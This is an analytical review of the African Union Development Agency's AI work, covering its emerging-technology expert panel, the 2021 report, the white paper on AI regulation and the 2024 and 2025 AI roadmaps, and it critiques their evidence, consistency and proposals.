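# The African Union Development Agency's AI white paper, AI roadmap and expert panel on emerging technologies

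## Who advises the African Union on AI, and how did the work begin?

The African Union Development Agency, or AUDA-NEPAD, runs and coordinates development programmes for the African Union (AU), the organisation of all 55 African states. Since 2021 the agency has advised African governments on artificial intelligence through a report, a white paper and a roadmap. It produced them with a standing group of ten experts, the African Union High-Level Panel on Emerging Technologies (APET).

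The AU, founded in 2001, replaced the Organisation of African Unity. Its Assembly of heads of state and government takes the most important decisions, and the African Union Commission in Addis Ababa serves as its secretariat. AUDA-NEPAD is a separate body with offices in Midrand, South Africa. NEPAD stands for the New Partnership for Africa's Development, and the agency was formerly the NEPAD Planning and Coordinating Agency, created in February 2010. Both bodies work towards Agenda 2063, a 50-year development plan that African heads of state adopted in May 2013. Its goals range from modern farming to continental financial institutions, and AUDA-NEPAD presents AI as a way to reach them.

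### The panel

AUDA-NEPAD's white paper, *Regulation and Responsible Adoption of AI in Africa* (2024), traces the work to the AU's technical committee on education, science and technology. The committee asked the Commission and the agency to guide governments on emerging technologies, including the regulation and ethics these would require, and told the agency to set up a system for getting expert advice. APET's *Harnessing Innovation and Emerging Technologies to Address the Impact of COVID-19* also traces the instruction to ministers. NEPAD's press release, *African Union Commission Appoints High Level African Panel on Emerging Technologies* (2016), attributes it to the heads of state, who agreed on it in January 2016. The ministers probably made the request and the heads of state then approved it.

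In December 2016 Nkosazana Dlamini Zuma, then chairperson of the Commission, appointed the panel's ten members. Calestous Juma of Harvard University and Yaye Kène Gassama of Cheikh Anta Diop University in Dakar, a former research minister of Senegal, co-chaired the panel. Juma has since died, and Gassama now chairs alone. Another member, the systems engineer Oye Ibidapo-Obe, also died, leaving eight people on the panel until Dlamini Zuma's successor filled the two vacancies, as AUDA-NEPAD's *African Union High Level Panel on Emerging Technologies Appoints Two New Members* (2022) records. Later lists add Abubakar Sani Sambo and William Wasswa.

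AUDA-NEPAD's page about the panel sets out broad terms of reference for APET. The panel is to identify the technologies that matter for Africa and advise on their benefits and harms, including the risks to a country of not adopting them. It is also to specify the laboratories, staff and enforcement needed to use a technology safely, and to bring national rules closer together, possibly through regional economic communities such as ECOWAS in west Africa and SADC in the south. A single government can ask for advice too, but only on a matter with implications for regional cooperation.

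A joint secretariat of AUDA-NEPAD and Commission staff does research for each APET report, collects submissions from outside experts and helps write the text. The conclusions are meant to be the panel's own. The panel then submits the report to the chairperson of the Commission, who passes it through the AU's subsidiary bodies to the summit of heads of state.

After a survey, APET drew up a list of ten priority technologies that included AI, but its first three reports covered gene drives (engineered genes that spread through a wild population, here to control malaria), drones for farming, and micro-grids (small local electricity networks). Heads of state endorsed the reports' recommendations in January 2018.

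### Where the AI expertise comes from

These early subjects match the panel members' expertise. Abdallah Daar is a professor of public health with a post in surgery, and Francine Ntoumi directs a medical research foundation in Congo-Brazzaville. Shireen Assem works on the genetic engineering of crops in Egypt. Karim Maredia runs a technology access programme at an American college of agriculture, Roseanne Diab has a background in environmental science, and Sambo, a mechanical engineer, used to head Nigeria's energy commission. Gassama, Berhanu Abegaz and Rachel Chikwamba have led or helped to lead a ministry, an academy of sciences and a research council, respectively. Wasswa, a biomedical engineer at Mbarara University in Uganda, is the only panel member on the white paper's list of AI specialists.

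So the panel has to get its knowledge of AI from outside, and it has drawn on two overlapping groups. Nineteen people drafted the 2021 report. Six were AUDA-NEPAD staff, and seven of the other thirteen worked at South African universities. The white paper lists 27 "AI experts and researchers", including Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria and the company Lelapa AI; Kathleen Siminyu of the Mozilla Foundation in Kenya; Chinasa Okolo of Cornell University; and Seydina Ndiaye of the Virtual University of Senegal.

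Of the 27, four are agency staff, one (Bhekani Mbuli) belongs to the panel's secretariat, and another (Wasswa) sits on the panel. The other 21 are outsiders, five of them listed under Ghana and four under South Africa. None is listed under a North African country, which is a gap in a document addressed to the whole continent.

Three AUDA-NEPAD officials, Aggrey Ambali, Justina Dugbazah and Barbara Glover, were in the secretariat, among the 2021 drafters and among the 27 experts. Formally, the staff support the panel and the panel draws the conclusions, but in practice the two roles are hard to separate. The white paper drops the distinction, stating that it uses the "roles and opinions" of the agency and the panel interchangeably.

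### The 2021 report

APET's *AI for Africa* is dated August 2021, though AUDA-NEPAD's *Pioneering Africa's AI Future* (2023) puts its release in February 2023. *AI for Africa* is the longest statement of the panel's thinking before the white paper. According to a notice at the front, the findings are the authors' own and do not necessarily represent the view of the agency or of any AU state.

APET cites projections that AI could double the growth rate of African economies by 2035, and reasons that even a fraction of this increase would reduce poverty. It sees Africa's young population as a particular advantage, because 60% of Africans are under 25 and, with training, could do AI work for the rest of the world. The obstacles are unreliable electricity, thin internet coverage, scarce data and computing power, and a shortage of skills and policy. APET therefore argues that governments need to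 act quickly.

The figures behind this argument are weak. APET cites an estimate by the consultancy PwC that AI could add 14% to world output by 2030, and gives the amount as $115.7 trillion. That would imply a world economy of more than $800 trillion, so the figure is almost certainly a mistake for $15.7 trillion. APET then says Africa could gain $1.2 trillion, but that figure is for a group that also includes Oceania and some Asian markets.

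Most of the evidence consists of cases, arranged under agriculture, mining, manufacturing, health, energy, education, finance, cultural heritage and public services. APET goes furthest into FarmDrive, a service for smallholder farmers, and the case shows what the authors have in mind. Less than 1% of African bank lending goes to agriculture, partly because banks have no cheap way to judge whether a small farmer will repay. A farmer registers with FarmDrive by text message and records income and spending on a phone. A machine-learning model combines these records with other data into a credit score, a lender decides on that basis, and the loan arrives as mobile money. (APET counts FarmDrive among South African start-ups, but the web address in its own bibliography is Kenyan.)

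In another case, drones and image analysis at the Grootegeluk coal mine in South Africa supply survey data every 12-hour shift, compared with twice a month from manual surveys. DataProphet, also South African, uses a factory's production history to predict defects in castings. Envisionit Deep AI in South Africa and ChestEye in Nigeria read chest X-rays in places with too few radiologists, and rank patients by urgency. Researchers in Morocco use a neural network to predict monthly sunlight for solar power. Five South African universities analyse student data to help students who are likely to fail.

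These examples show that Africans were building and using AI by 2021, but they provide much less evidence that it worked. APET reports that the availability of medical supplies rose by 50% in Kenya and that women shea farmers in Ghana earned over 50% more within six months, but cites no study for either claim. There is also an apparent conflict of interest. One health example is a system for tracking cancer patients from the Ugandan firm Global Auto Systems. According to AUDA-NEPAD's page, the firm's chief executive is Wasswa, one of the report's drafters. The report does not mention this connection.

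The editing is also poor. A table matching AI uses to the goals of Agenda 2063 repeats the same two sentences for five goals, on democracy, institutions, peace, stability and the AU's security architecture. A reviewer's comment, "The number order on this table does not make sense", is still in the published text. More seriously for a policy document, APET contradicts itself on the state of African AI policy. In the introduction, it counts Kenya and Tunisia among the countries releasing AI strategies or declarations, but in the policy chapter it says that no African country had yet developed a specific strategy.

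#### Principles, rules and targets

APET's guiding idea is "African solutions to African problems". It warns governments against copying frameworks made in the global North, and proposes a federated approach in which the AU handles what is common to the continent and each state handles the rest. This is sensible for 55 countries with very different means. But the panel borrowed an important part of its own text from the North. The five rules in its principle of "AI for good of all" come, with small changes, from a 2018 report by Britain's House of Lords, and APET does little to work out how they would apply differently in Lagos or Lusaka.

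The white paper recommends separate rules for AI in politics, warfare and healthcare, because AI can do the most damage there, and highly restrictive rules on deepfakes. It also recommends that African states join the campaign to ban offensive autonomous weapons. Developers and regulators should test systems, especially medical ones, on every population group that will use them, since a model can do well on average and fail for one group. Governments can rely on guidelines and principles until formal regulation exists.

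The report also contains a handful of targets that somebody could later check:

- AI policies in at least 30 African countries within five years
- 400 African PhDs in AI, data science and related fields, also within five years
- an AI centre of excellence in every African country by 2030
- 50 million young Africans with skills in AI, data science and similar technologies by 2063.

Other proposals have no dates, such as an AU fund for start-ups, a supercomputing project and a continental pool of open data. In the closing chapter, APET asks every state for a national strategy with indicators of progress, and for an institute to coordinate the work, modelled on South Africa's Centre for AI Research. It also calls for coding lessons from primary school, an agreed set of standard software tools, and money for research and small firms. The AU would create an African Institute for AI above the national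 institutes. APET gives no costs for any of these proposals and does not say who in the AU would set up the African institute. The table of contents lists a section of recommendations on policy and regulation, but the chapter does not include it.

#### Ethics and risk

The ethics chapter covers bias better than most other topics. Machine-learning systems find patterns in past data, so prejudice in the data carries over into their decisions. APET's examples are people who cannot get a home loan because of their race, age, nationality or gender, speech software that fails on women's voices, and face recognition that fails on black women. The proposed remedy is vague agreements between industry and government to ensure transparency and fairness. Much of the chapter then discusses robots that care for the old and whether a machine can bear moral responsibility, which were remote concerns for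 most African ministries in 2021. That discussion does raise one practical question: if engineers build ethical rules into machines, how can Africans make sure that the rules reflect African values as well as Western ones?

APET reports that women make up less than 30% of the world's researchers and less than 22% of people in AI-related fields. It expects automation to hit clerical and bank-teller jobs, which women mostly hold.

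The panel's view of the larger dangers shifts over the course of the report. Early on, the report names unemployment and inequality as the greatest dangers in the short to medium term, and calls doomsday scenarios fictional. A few pages later it calls mass unemployment a myth, because earlier industrial revolutions created new work. Later still it advises governments to consider a universal basic income. The report also has a section on artificial general intelligence, a machine able to learn any intellectual task that a human can. This section presents the warnings of Stephen Hawking and Stuart Russell and the scepticism of Andrew Ng, and mentions research on keeping such a system under control, without taking a side. None of the report's recommendations follow from this section. That was an ordinary position for a development agency in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released.

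### From expert meetings to a white paper

While the report was being prepared, APET had already begun consulting on a more ambitious document, a continental strategy. The APET secretariat's blog post *A New Dawn* (2023) dates the first meetings with AI experts to 2021. The plan at that stage included national AI regulators, codes of ethics and a pan-African legislative framework. One gathering took place in Dakar, and a writing workshop followed in Kigali from 27 February to 3 March 2023. According to AUDA-NEPAD's *Artificial Intelligence is at the core of discussions in Rwanda* (2023), the workshop was meant to finalise the draft. Experts met again in Addis Ababa from 7 to 11 August 2023 with the same aim.

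The result was the white paper. Its imprint is dated June 2023, two months before the Addis Ababa meeting, and AUDA-NEPAD circulated it in 2024. The text still refers to itself as "this Continental Strategy" in places, which reflects its original purpose. In July 2024, the AU's Executive Council endorsed a different document under that name, the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024).

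Much of the money came from abroad. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), which funds research in developing countries, and Sweden's development agency Sida ran a four-year programme, AI4D Africa. AI4D lists a grant of 342,800 Canadian dollars to AUDA-NEPAD and a plan to seek ratification of the resulting policy by heads of state in 2022, but the drafters were still at work in August 2023. IDRC's *Meet the AI4D Africa partners leading policy research* describes the purpose as a model AI policy that governments could use. The foreign funding is somewhat awkward, since the secretariat complains in APET's blog post that outside funding of AI in Africa often pulls priorities away from African experts. In this case, though, the named authors were largely African.

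After launching the white paper and a first roadmap, AUDA-NEPAD asked policymakers, funders, technology companies and academics for comments. It gathered them through email surveys, workshops and interviews over several months, according to IDRC's *Towards an Africa-wide strategy for artificial intelligence*. The agency also presented both documents at the trade fair AI Expo Africa. The fair's *AUDA-NEPAD AI Dialogue Focuses on Continental Strategy* reports more than 50 contributing experts, about twice as many as the white paper names. IDRC has since funded a second project at AUDA-NEPAD, led by Glover. According to AI4D's *Advancing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in African Union Member States*, the project aims to help AU states use AI responsibly, in line with the strategy that the Executive Council endorsed.

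## What does the white paper recommend, and how well does it argue?

The white paper aims to get African countries using AI and to deal with the risks of certain uses. Most of its advice is for national governments.

The copy on the Digital Watch website is dated April 2024 at the top, but the content better fits the June 2023 date in the imprint. For example, the paper gives a count of African AI laws from September 2022 and describes a data centre in Kigali as due to open in early 2023. A minister who received the paper in 2024 was therefore reading mostly about conditions in 2022.

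The advice falls into six areas: skills, infrastructure and data, regulation and safety, the AI economy, partnerships, and monitoring.

### Skills, infrastructure and money

AUDA-NEPAD starts with schooling. It reports that 87% of African children cannot read and understand a simple text by age ten, so AI courses alone would help very few of them. It proposes machine-translated children's stories in local languages and, where teachers are scarce, tutoring apps that children can talk to. For adults, it wants basic digital training in English, French and the larger regional languages, a free online platform for more advanced AI courses, and short qualifications for people coming from other fields. It expects training companies to do better selling to employers and governments than to individuals, who may not be able to pay.

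Two new institutions would support this work. An African AI Research Institute, spread over several countries, would train researchers and study bias, privacy and liability. An African Digital Entrepreneurial Institute would help small firms.

The advice on data centres is better reasoned than most of the paper. Africa has about 17% of the world's people but less than 1% of its data-centre capacity, and more than two thirds of that is in South Africa. Up to 80% of African data is stored in places such as Marseille, which makes services slower, sends money abroad and leaves Africans with less control. AUDA-NEPAD also points out that Africa's existing centres are underused and that national grids are unreliable. It therefore advises governments to first create demand for the centres they have, then share regional ones that run on their own green power, rather than simply build more.

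The targets for 2030 include broadband for at least 75% of the continent and one African supercomputer among the world's top 50. Africa's most powerful supercomputer at the time, in Morocco, ranked 98th. AUDA-NEPAD also recommends that governments make phones cheaper, since an average smartphone costs 45% of a month's income in sub-Saharan Africa. It cites Pakistan, where sales of mobile devices rose by 25% after the government removed value-added tax.

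The white paper recommends requiring foreign technology companies to follow local data rules before offering services, share revenue, and work with governments to jointly manage servers that hold African data. A company that refused could lose access to the market. That threat is serious coming from Nigeria but much less so from a small country acting alone, which is a reason for African countries to negotiate together.

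For the AI economy, AUDA-NEPAD recommends tax breaks, government purchases of AI systems, and an African Union AI Fund of US$100 million over five years, with 70% for start-ups and 30% for research. The AU or the agency would also set up a committee of experts on partnerships and the economy to bring local and foreign organisations together, monitor AI activities across the continent, and evaluate their effects. This could be a conflict of interest, because the committee would be judging the success of partnerships it had promoted.

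The advice on partnerships is otherwise vague. It calls for communication strategies and a "digital and physical identity for AI in Africa", but doesn't explain what that identity would be.

### Soft rules first

AUDA-NEPAD wants every country to have a national AI strategy, a data protection law, and ways to audit and explain AI systems. Beyond that, it prefers to start with voluntary codes and guidelines for companies. Each industry would write its own code of conduct. Certification bodies would check systems against published standards, and regulators would let firms test new products in regulatory sandboxes for a limited time under an agreed plan. A national AI council or ethics board would advise. Governments would pass new laws only for a specific concern that the market and voluntary rules cannot handle.

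In *Towards Ethical AI Regulation in Africa*, published by the digital-policy group CIPESA, Fokane describes this as a mixed model, in which the potential for harm determines whether the rules are hard or soft. This is a generous reading. AUDA-NEPAD names three areas where hard law is probably the only option: copyright and patents; investment, technology transfer, intellectual property and accountability; and unfair competition. These laws mostly protect companies. If an algorithm wrongly refused someone a loan, that person would have to rely on the word "accountability", which the white paper does not explain.

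However, the white paper's chapter on data recommends that AU states create "unified legal systems" that define AI ethics and impose binding obligations across the continent. Elsewhere, the paper argues that data protection is not enough and that people need legal protection against algorithmic bias and discrimination. It does not reconcile these recommendations with its preference for soft rules, so a ministry could cite it to support either light or strict regulation.

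The case for soft rules is that an industry can revise a code faster than a parliament can amend a law, companies spend less on compliance, and regulators can concentrate on the serious cases. Many African governments also lack the money, experts and data to assess AI's risks or enforce a complicated law. As of September 2022, AUDA-NEPAD had found AI legislation in only one African country, Mauritius, which covered only the licensing of AI-enabled investment services.

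The agency compares three foreign models:

- The European Union's AI Act, at that time still a proposal, bans some uses of AI, regulates high-risk ones and leaves the rest to voluntary codes.
- A proposed American law, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, would make large companies assess the impact of automated systems that take critical decisions.
- Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework is voluntary. Organisations use a self-assessment guide to check their own practices, and choose how closely a human must supervise a system according to how likely and how severe the harm would be.

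AUDA-NEPAD most favors Singapore's self-regulatory framework because it keeps costs down. But self-regulation works only if companies have a reason to comply and the government can step in when they don't. Weak state capacity makes voluntary rules attractive, but it also makes it harder for governments to step in. The white paper describes African markets as dominated by foreign technology companies, some of them richer than entire countries, but does not explain why these companies would follow an African government's voluntary code.

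Britain's experience is another warning about relying on sector-by-sector rules. Its government chose them in 2018 but later proposed adding some common ones, because the sector rules overlapped and were inconsistent. AUDA-NEPAD reports this but still gives industry codes the leading role.

Fokane reports a broader worry among academics and civil society groups in the global South that rules imported from the North will not suit local conditions. The agency shares this concern in principle, and its white paper gives some African examples. Mauritius created a sandbox licence for AI activities that existing law does not cover. In Uganda, a UN data unit worked with the government to develop nine foundational and 34 guiding ethical principles. The agency adds that principles do little without a way to enforce them, and suggests borrowing from medicine, which has ethics committees, professional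 licences and codes of conduct.

The most instructive African case is from 2021, when South Africa became the first country to grant a patent that named an AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. South Africa does not formally examine patent applications, so the applicant only had to complete the filing, and the grant was not a considered legal decision. Other patent offices had rejected similar applications. AUDA-NEPAD concludes that countries should standardise their policies. The case also shows that a rule has little effect if no official checks whether applicants meet it.

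### Evidence on readiness, language and gender

To show that Africa is behind, AUDA-NEPAD uses an index by the consultancy Oxford Insights, which scores how ready governments are to use AI. In 2022 North Africa averaged 38.59 points out of 100 and sub-Saharan Africa 29.38, against a world average of 44.61. Mauritius scored highest in Africa with 53.38 and ranked 57th in the world. No African country scored well for its technology sector.

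These scores support the claim that African governments are poorly prepared, but they are weak evidence of how much AI Africans use or whether it helps them, and even weaker evidence that national strategies work. AUDA-NEPAD credits Mauritius's AI strategy with helping the country rank first. But according to Fokane, the index's 2023 edition counts strategy as part of a government's score. So a country can move up by publishing a strategy, even if nobody carries it out.

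The case for African-language AI is much stronger. About 34 million people in Ethiopia speak Oromo, and Wikipedia had 786 articles in the language. Swedish has 9.6 million speakers and over 3 million articles. Google Translate covered only 13 African languages out of more than 2,000. (The paper does not date these counts, and they were probably old by 2023.)

AUDA-NEPAD clearly explains the cause. A translation system learns from parallel texts, which are the same sentences in two languages. The European Union produces huge numbers of them because professionals translate its policies and documents into many European languages. African languages have few such texts, and those that exist are scattered or not public. Masakhane, a network of African researchers, has been collecting government documents, religious texts, literature and news to fill the gap. It has built basic translation models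 for 16 African languages and made them free to use and improve.

The remedy here addresses the cause of the problem, and governments could help at once by publishing official documents in more languages. However, the paper does not report how accurate the 16 models are. It also describes two speech projects with clear practical uses. One, in Senegal, collects recordings in Wolof so that people who cannot read can find a bus by speaking to an app. The other detects words for crops and diseases in Ugandan radio programmes, which helps researchers follow what is happening on farms.

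The section on gender has many figures but little about AI. Women worldwide are 26% less likely than men to have a smartphone, and 34% less likely in Africa. Between 2013 and 2017, the gender gap in internet use grew by about four percentage points in Africa. Women spend 2.6 times as much time as men on unpaid care and housework, which leaves them less time for paid work or training. AUDA-NEPAD recommends cheaper devices, grants and targets for women in science, childcare, parental leave for both men and women, and official statistics broken down by sex.

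These are reasonable measures, but much of the evidence comes from outside Africa. The finding that 0.5% of 15-year-old girls want to work in computing, compared with 5% of boys, is from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Some figures are also garbled. The paper states that 24% of women graduates in 2015 were in engineering, manufacturing and construction, and cites this as evidence that few women enter these fields. The original figure was probably the percentage of graduates in those subjects who were women.

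The chapter on data relies partly on interviews with 30 data scientists, researchers, policymakers and entrepreneurs in Africa. They describe slow and costly permissions, hospitals that still keep paper records, and researchers who will not share data. To protect the interviewees' identities, the chapter presents the results through an invented company, "Health Solutions Lab", which has spent US$500,000 on research and built a system to detect strokes. Confidentiality is a good reason for this, but readers cannot tell which details are real or how many of the 30 people had each problem.

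### How it treats risk

AUDA-NEPAD is most convincing on bias. It discusses Harambee, a South African programme that uses AI to help young people find work. Because of apartheid, poor black South Africans often still live far from jobs and good schools. A model that predicts success from people's addresses could therefore disadvantage them even without data on race. The agency lists location and educational background among the proxies that can reproduce inequality, and reports that the programme did not address transparency, fairness or bias. It also describes algorithms as political and cultural as well as technical.

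The chapter on the benefits of AI contradicts this by listing impartiality as an advantage: "AI can make unbiased decisions because the technology is not driven by". The sentence breaks off there, presumably before a word such as "emotions". An official who read only that chapter could conclude that using an algorithm prevents biased decisions.

AUDA-NEPAD is also inconsistent about jobs. It lists the idea that AI will replace all human jobs as a myth, though it calls the fear justifiable. It then repeats a prediction that by 2025 there would be "no good office jobs for people", and later reports that past technologies created new jobs and industries but that AI is unlikely to do the same. Its best figures are from Kenya, where mobile payments eliminated about 6,000 banking jobs between 2014 and 2017 while the number of payment agents rose by almost 70,000. Those agents did work that mobile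 money had created, but AI might also automate the new tasks it creates, so the Kenyan figures offer only limited reassurance.

The white paper dismisses the idea that more advanced AI could come to dominate humans, listing it under "myths" in a short paragraph about robots enslaving people. Its only argument is that machines cannot think as humans do and will hardly learn to. This is weak, because a system would not have to think like a human to cause harm that people could not easily stop. The argument also conflicts with a passage a few pages earlier, where AUDA-NEPAD writes that researchers are working towards AI that can learn any intellectual task, and that such AI could surpass human intelligence. The panel's 2021 report at least set out both sides of this debate.

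The agency also claims that AI "does not display creativity". Its example is Quill, a program that turns company data into earnings reports. Quill was a poor choice for a paper dated seven months after the release of ChatGPT, and by late 2026 the claim is out of date. A government would be making a mistake if it planned its schools and labour market on the assumption that creative work is safe from AI.

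#### Surveillance

Surveillance was a much more immediate issue for African governments. AUDA-NEPAD's list of partnerships that help countries adopt AI includes Uganda's facial recognition system from the Chinese company Huawei and Zimbabwe's agreement with CloudWalk, a Guangzhou start-up, for large-scale facial recognition across the country. These deals appear alongside drones that deliver blood in Rwanda and a coding programme run with Microsoft. The list does not mention what the police may do with the images, who can see them, or how a person could challenge a false match.

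Elsewhere, the paper's overview of national strategies names facial recognition as an issue that Africa needs to address, and warns that it should not harm "the environment and cultural rights", an odd choice of rights. The same overview credits Egypt's strategy with addressing mass government surveillance and censorship, but does not explain how. The paper's description of Europe's approach mentions a class of prohibited AI systems but gives no examples. None of these passages would help a government decide whether to ban live facial recognition in public places.

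In the overview, AUDA-NEPAD reports criticism of laws that require data to stay inside a country, including the concern that they could make mass surveillance legal. Two chapters later, it recommends keeping more data on the continent. The two positions are compatible if the data is stored in a neighbouring country or if strong, independent regulators control access to it, but the agency does not state these conditions. This omission matters most where citizens have reason to fear their own government.

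### Text from elsewhere

Parts of the white paper seem to have been adapted from documents about other places. The clearest example is in the chapter on skills. AUDA-NEPAD first says that Canada's innovation clusters, which are publicly funded groups of companies and universities, could inspire African ones. It then describes five African "superclusters" as if they already existed, with more than 450 businesses and 60 colleges and universities. Like Canada's, they cover subjects including oceans, protein and advanced manufacturing. The ocean cluster is supposed to create 50,000 middle-class jobs in Africa.

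Later in the chapter, a list of programmes for young Africans includes a "First Nations and Inuit Youth Employment Strategy", named after indigenous peoples of Canada. The same pages contain a forecast that 8.5% of the students in an African coding scheme will be indigenous, and a hope that Africa will become one of the most innovative "countries" in the world. The white paper almost certainly adapts Canadian government text without fully revising it. This matters because the forecasts of jobs and growth then have no basis in African economies.

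Parts of the white paper may have a European source. The introduction warns against "fragmentation of the single market", and the executive summary invites readers to contribute to "the Commission's future decision-making". AUDA-NEPAD is not a commission, and both phrases would suit the European Commission, which published its own white paper on AI in February 2020. They don't prove copying, since the AU also has a Commission and is building a continental free trade area.

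The section on intellectual property switches to the first person singular ("I argue"), although the paper has dozens of authors. The section probably comes from an article by one scholar. It makes the good point that much African innovation takes place in farming and other informal work, where ordinary patents are of little use.

Some statements about African institutions are unreliable too. The paper calls the Pan African Intellectual Property Organisation "soon-to-be-established", but a few pages later describes it as an existing body with 17 member states. It also lists a 2019 African Union Framework on Artificial Intelligence without a reference. This seems inconsistent with the paper's own account of 2019, when African ministers asked for a working group on AI and a common African position. The paper also cites a Nigerian national AI policy from 2020, whereas Fokane describes Nigeria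 as still drafting its AI strategy. Officials who use the white paper as a template would need to check that the laws and institutions it names exist.

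## What does the roadmap ask governments to do, and by when?

The white paper contains many recommendations but few dates. AUDA-NEPAD tried to turn the same advice into a programme of work in its roadmap, which has two versions. The first, "Draft 1.0", is dated February 2024 and covers 2024 to 2033. The second, the *AI Roadmap for Africa 2025-2030*, is from February 2025, seven months after the African Union's Executive Council endorsed the Continental AI Strategy. AUDA-NEPAD presents this version as a practical companion to the strategy, which the African Union plans to carry out over the same years.

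### What changed between the two versions

The 2024 draft has 56 numbered recommendations under six pillars, which match the white paper's six areas of advice. The draft has no phases, and only one recommendation, for computing centres that run on green energy, has a calendar deadline (2030).

The 2025 roadmap keeps the six pillars and the funding proposals, but its summary lists five pillars because it combines the economy with partnerships. Monitoring is therefore the fifth pillar in the summary and the sixth in the body, so citing a pillar by number can cause confusion.

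| Subject | 2024 draft | 2025 roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| Timetable | 2024 to 2033, no phases | 2025 to 2027, 2028 to 2030, and a vision for later years |
| Law | One pan-African AI law for all countries to adopt | National rules, which the AU would help to harmonise |
| Levels of risk | None | High, medium and low |
| Companies that break the rules | Lower penalties if they report themselves | No such incentive |
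| Multinational companies | An obligation to open offices and laboratories in Africa | Mostly tax breaks and other incentives to invest |
| Workers who lose their jobs | Retraining, unemployment benefits and wage subsidies | Retraining |
| Annual AI trade show | US$1 billion of investment and 1,000 partnerships in five years | The show, without the targets |
| Funding | Two funds and a prize | The same |

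The 2025 version also drops the white paper's two proposed institutes for AI research and digital entrepreneurship, and relies on university centres and regional centres of excellence.

Some of these cuts are realistic. A single AI law for 55 countries would take many years to negotiate, and a small country that ordered a multinational to open a laboratory might lose the company's services. But dropping income support for displaced workers is hard to justify, because the new version includes plans for much more automation, including in government offices.

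### The timetable

The roadmap's first phase, from 2025 to 2027, has four milestones: regulation, university training, pilot projects and funding. By the end of this phase, AUDA-NEPAD wants AU states to have AI rules in force, regulators who can apply them, and regulatory sandboxes for health, education, finance and farming. Universities and technical colleges would teach AI and data science, with scholarships for women and young people and extra training for lecturers. There would also be an AU investment fund, start-up grants, incubators and tax breaks.

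In the pilots, farmers would get precision farming tools and smart irrigation, and clinics would get help diagnosing patients, treating them remotely and predicting outbreaks. Schools would try tutoring software for basic reading and arithmetic, which is a good choice given the reading problems the white paper describes. Governments would then use performance measures to decide which pilots to expand nationally.

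Testing before expanding is the best idea in the timetable. But AUDA-NEPAD does not suggest how to measure a pilot's results or explain when a government should stop one. The second phase already includes expanded remote treatment and AI-assisted diagnosis, so AUDA-NEPAD is assuming that the health pilots will succeed.

The second phase runs from 2028 to 2030 and covers public services, research centres and cross-border trade. The trade measures include automated customs clearance, systems for tracing food, and translation of contracts into African languages. AUDA-NEPAD also wants shared supercomputers, fellowships and exchanges for researchers.

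The plans for public services carry the greatest risks. AUDA-NEPAD expects AI to be part of public administration and digital identity systems "by 2028", the first year of the phase. The identity systems would check fingerprints, faces or other biometric data and use AI to detect fraud. If a system fails to recognise someone, that person could lose access to a pension or a clinic, and the roadmap does not require a manual alternative. It also proposes keeping citizens' records on a blockchain, a shared ledger that makes past entries very hard to alter. This protects records from tampering, but it can also make mistakes harder to correct and data harder to delete.

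AUDA-NEPAD also recommends "predictive governance" in justice, taxation and procurement, without defining the term. In a tax office it could mean forecasting next year's revenue, which is fairly harmless, or predicting which people will cheat. In a court it could mean estimating the backlog of cases or whether a defendant will reoffend. The more intrusive meaning seems to be the intended one, because the white paper's section on public procurement recommends video surveillance and software that can identify "high-risk areas and individuals". Police records show where officers have looked for crime as well as where it happened, so such software could keep sending them back to the same neighbourhoods.

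The roadmap introduces safeguards late. It schedules systems for checking fairness and bias in the same phase as the tools they would check, and regional councils to monitor AI risks only after 2030. A safer plan would have the checks working before a court or tax office used a prediction about a person.

Governments also have a second timetable to follow, which the chairperson of the AU Commission, Mahamoud Ali Youssouf, set out at a summit in Kigali in April 2025. It schedules governance and fundraising for 2025 and 2026, a review for 2027, and AI projects for 2028 to 2030, according to Xinhua's *AU Commission chief urges Africa to mobilize resources for AI development*. The roadmap allows an extra year for the groundwork but starts its pilots during that period. The difference is small, but a ministry planning its 2027 budget would need to know whether to pay for a review or for pilots.

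### Risk tiers, certificates and audits

The 2025 roadmap has four main regulatory proposals. Governments would sort AI uses into high, medium and low risk and supervise each tier differently. Developers would have to meet ethical standards and get a certificate before releasing a system. Audits would check whether automated decisions are fair and explainable. A national AI council would oversee the policy and give the government technical advice. Governments would also add AI to their existing laws on data protection, consumer rights and intellectual property.

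Risk tiers make sense for countries with few regulators, because officials can spend their time on systems that diagnose cancer rather than ones that recommend music. But AUDA-NEPAD does not give criteria for the tiers, examples of what belongs in them, or the duties that come with each. One country could class a model that a bank uses to refuse loans as high risk and require an audit, while its neighbour classes it as medium risk and requires nothing. A bank operating in both countries would then face different rules, which AUDA-NEPAD hopes to avoid through harmonisation.

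Unlike the European Union's AI Act, the roadmap also has no tier for uses that a government should ban. A country that copied its three tiers would have no obvious place for a use such as scoring citizens on their political loyalty.

The proposal for certificates is confusing because AUDA-NEPAD describes certification both as self-regulation that complements the law and as something it would require before deployment. Certificates would be worth little if companies certified themselves, but somebody would have to set up and pay for an independent body and give it the power to refuse. The roadmap does not specify which approach to use, who would carry out the audits, how often, or whether the public would see the results.

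The 2024 draft was more specific on this point. AUDA-NEPAD suggested that companies assess their own ethics and report breaches to a regulator in return for a smaller penalty. They would also have to renew their licences after an audit, as doctors and lawyers do. The scheme at least gave companies a reason to cooperate, but the 2025 version leaves it out.

One passage describes the national council as advising the government and overseeing policy, while another has it overseeing companies' compliance. An advisory council can be a few professors who meet four times a year, but one that checks compliance needs investigators, access to company records and legal powers. A government would have to choose between the two before drafting the law.

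### Who does the work and who checks it

AUDA-NEPAD gives itself the leading role of coordinating the roadmap, raising money, supporting training and tracking progress. The AU Commission and the regional economic communities would align national policies. National governments would have the most expensive jobs: writing and enforcing the rules, building data centres and networks, and putting AI into public services. Companies and universities would do research and train people.

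The chapter on roles assigns none to courts or data protection authorities, although they are the bodies most likely to hear from people harmed by an AI system. The governance plans include civil society groups mainly as participants in discussions.

AUDA-NEPAD proposes four monitoring tools:

- An AI readiness index would score each country's infrastructure, governance, research and workforce. It would build on existing methods, including one from UNESCO.
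- An online dashboard would show AI use, investment and compliance with AU policies, in real time where possible.
- An annual report would cover trends across the continent.
- An AI Governance Advisory Council would give expert advice on ethics, safety and regulation.

The dashboard would be useful if the data were good, but I doubt they would be. AUDA-NEPAD writes in the white paper that economic data are hard to collect in Africa because there are too few digital devices for surveys. A real-time picture of AI use in 55 countries would be much harder to produce. An annual survey of a few simple facts, such as which public bodies use AI and for what, would be cheaper and probably more accurate.

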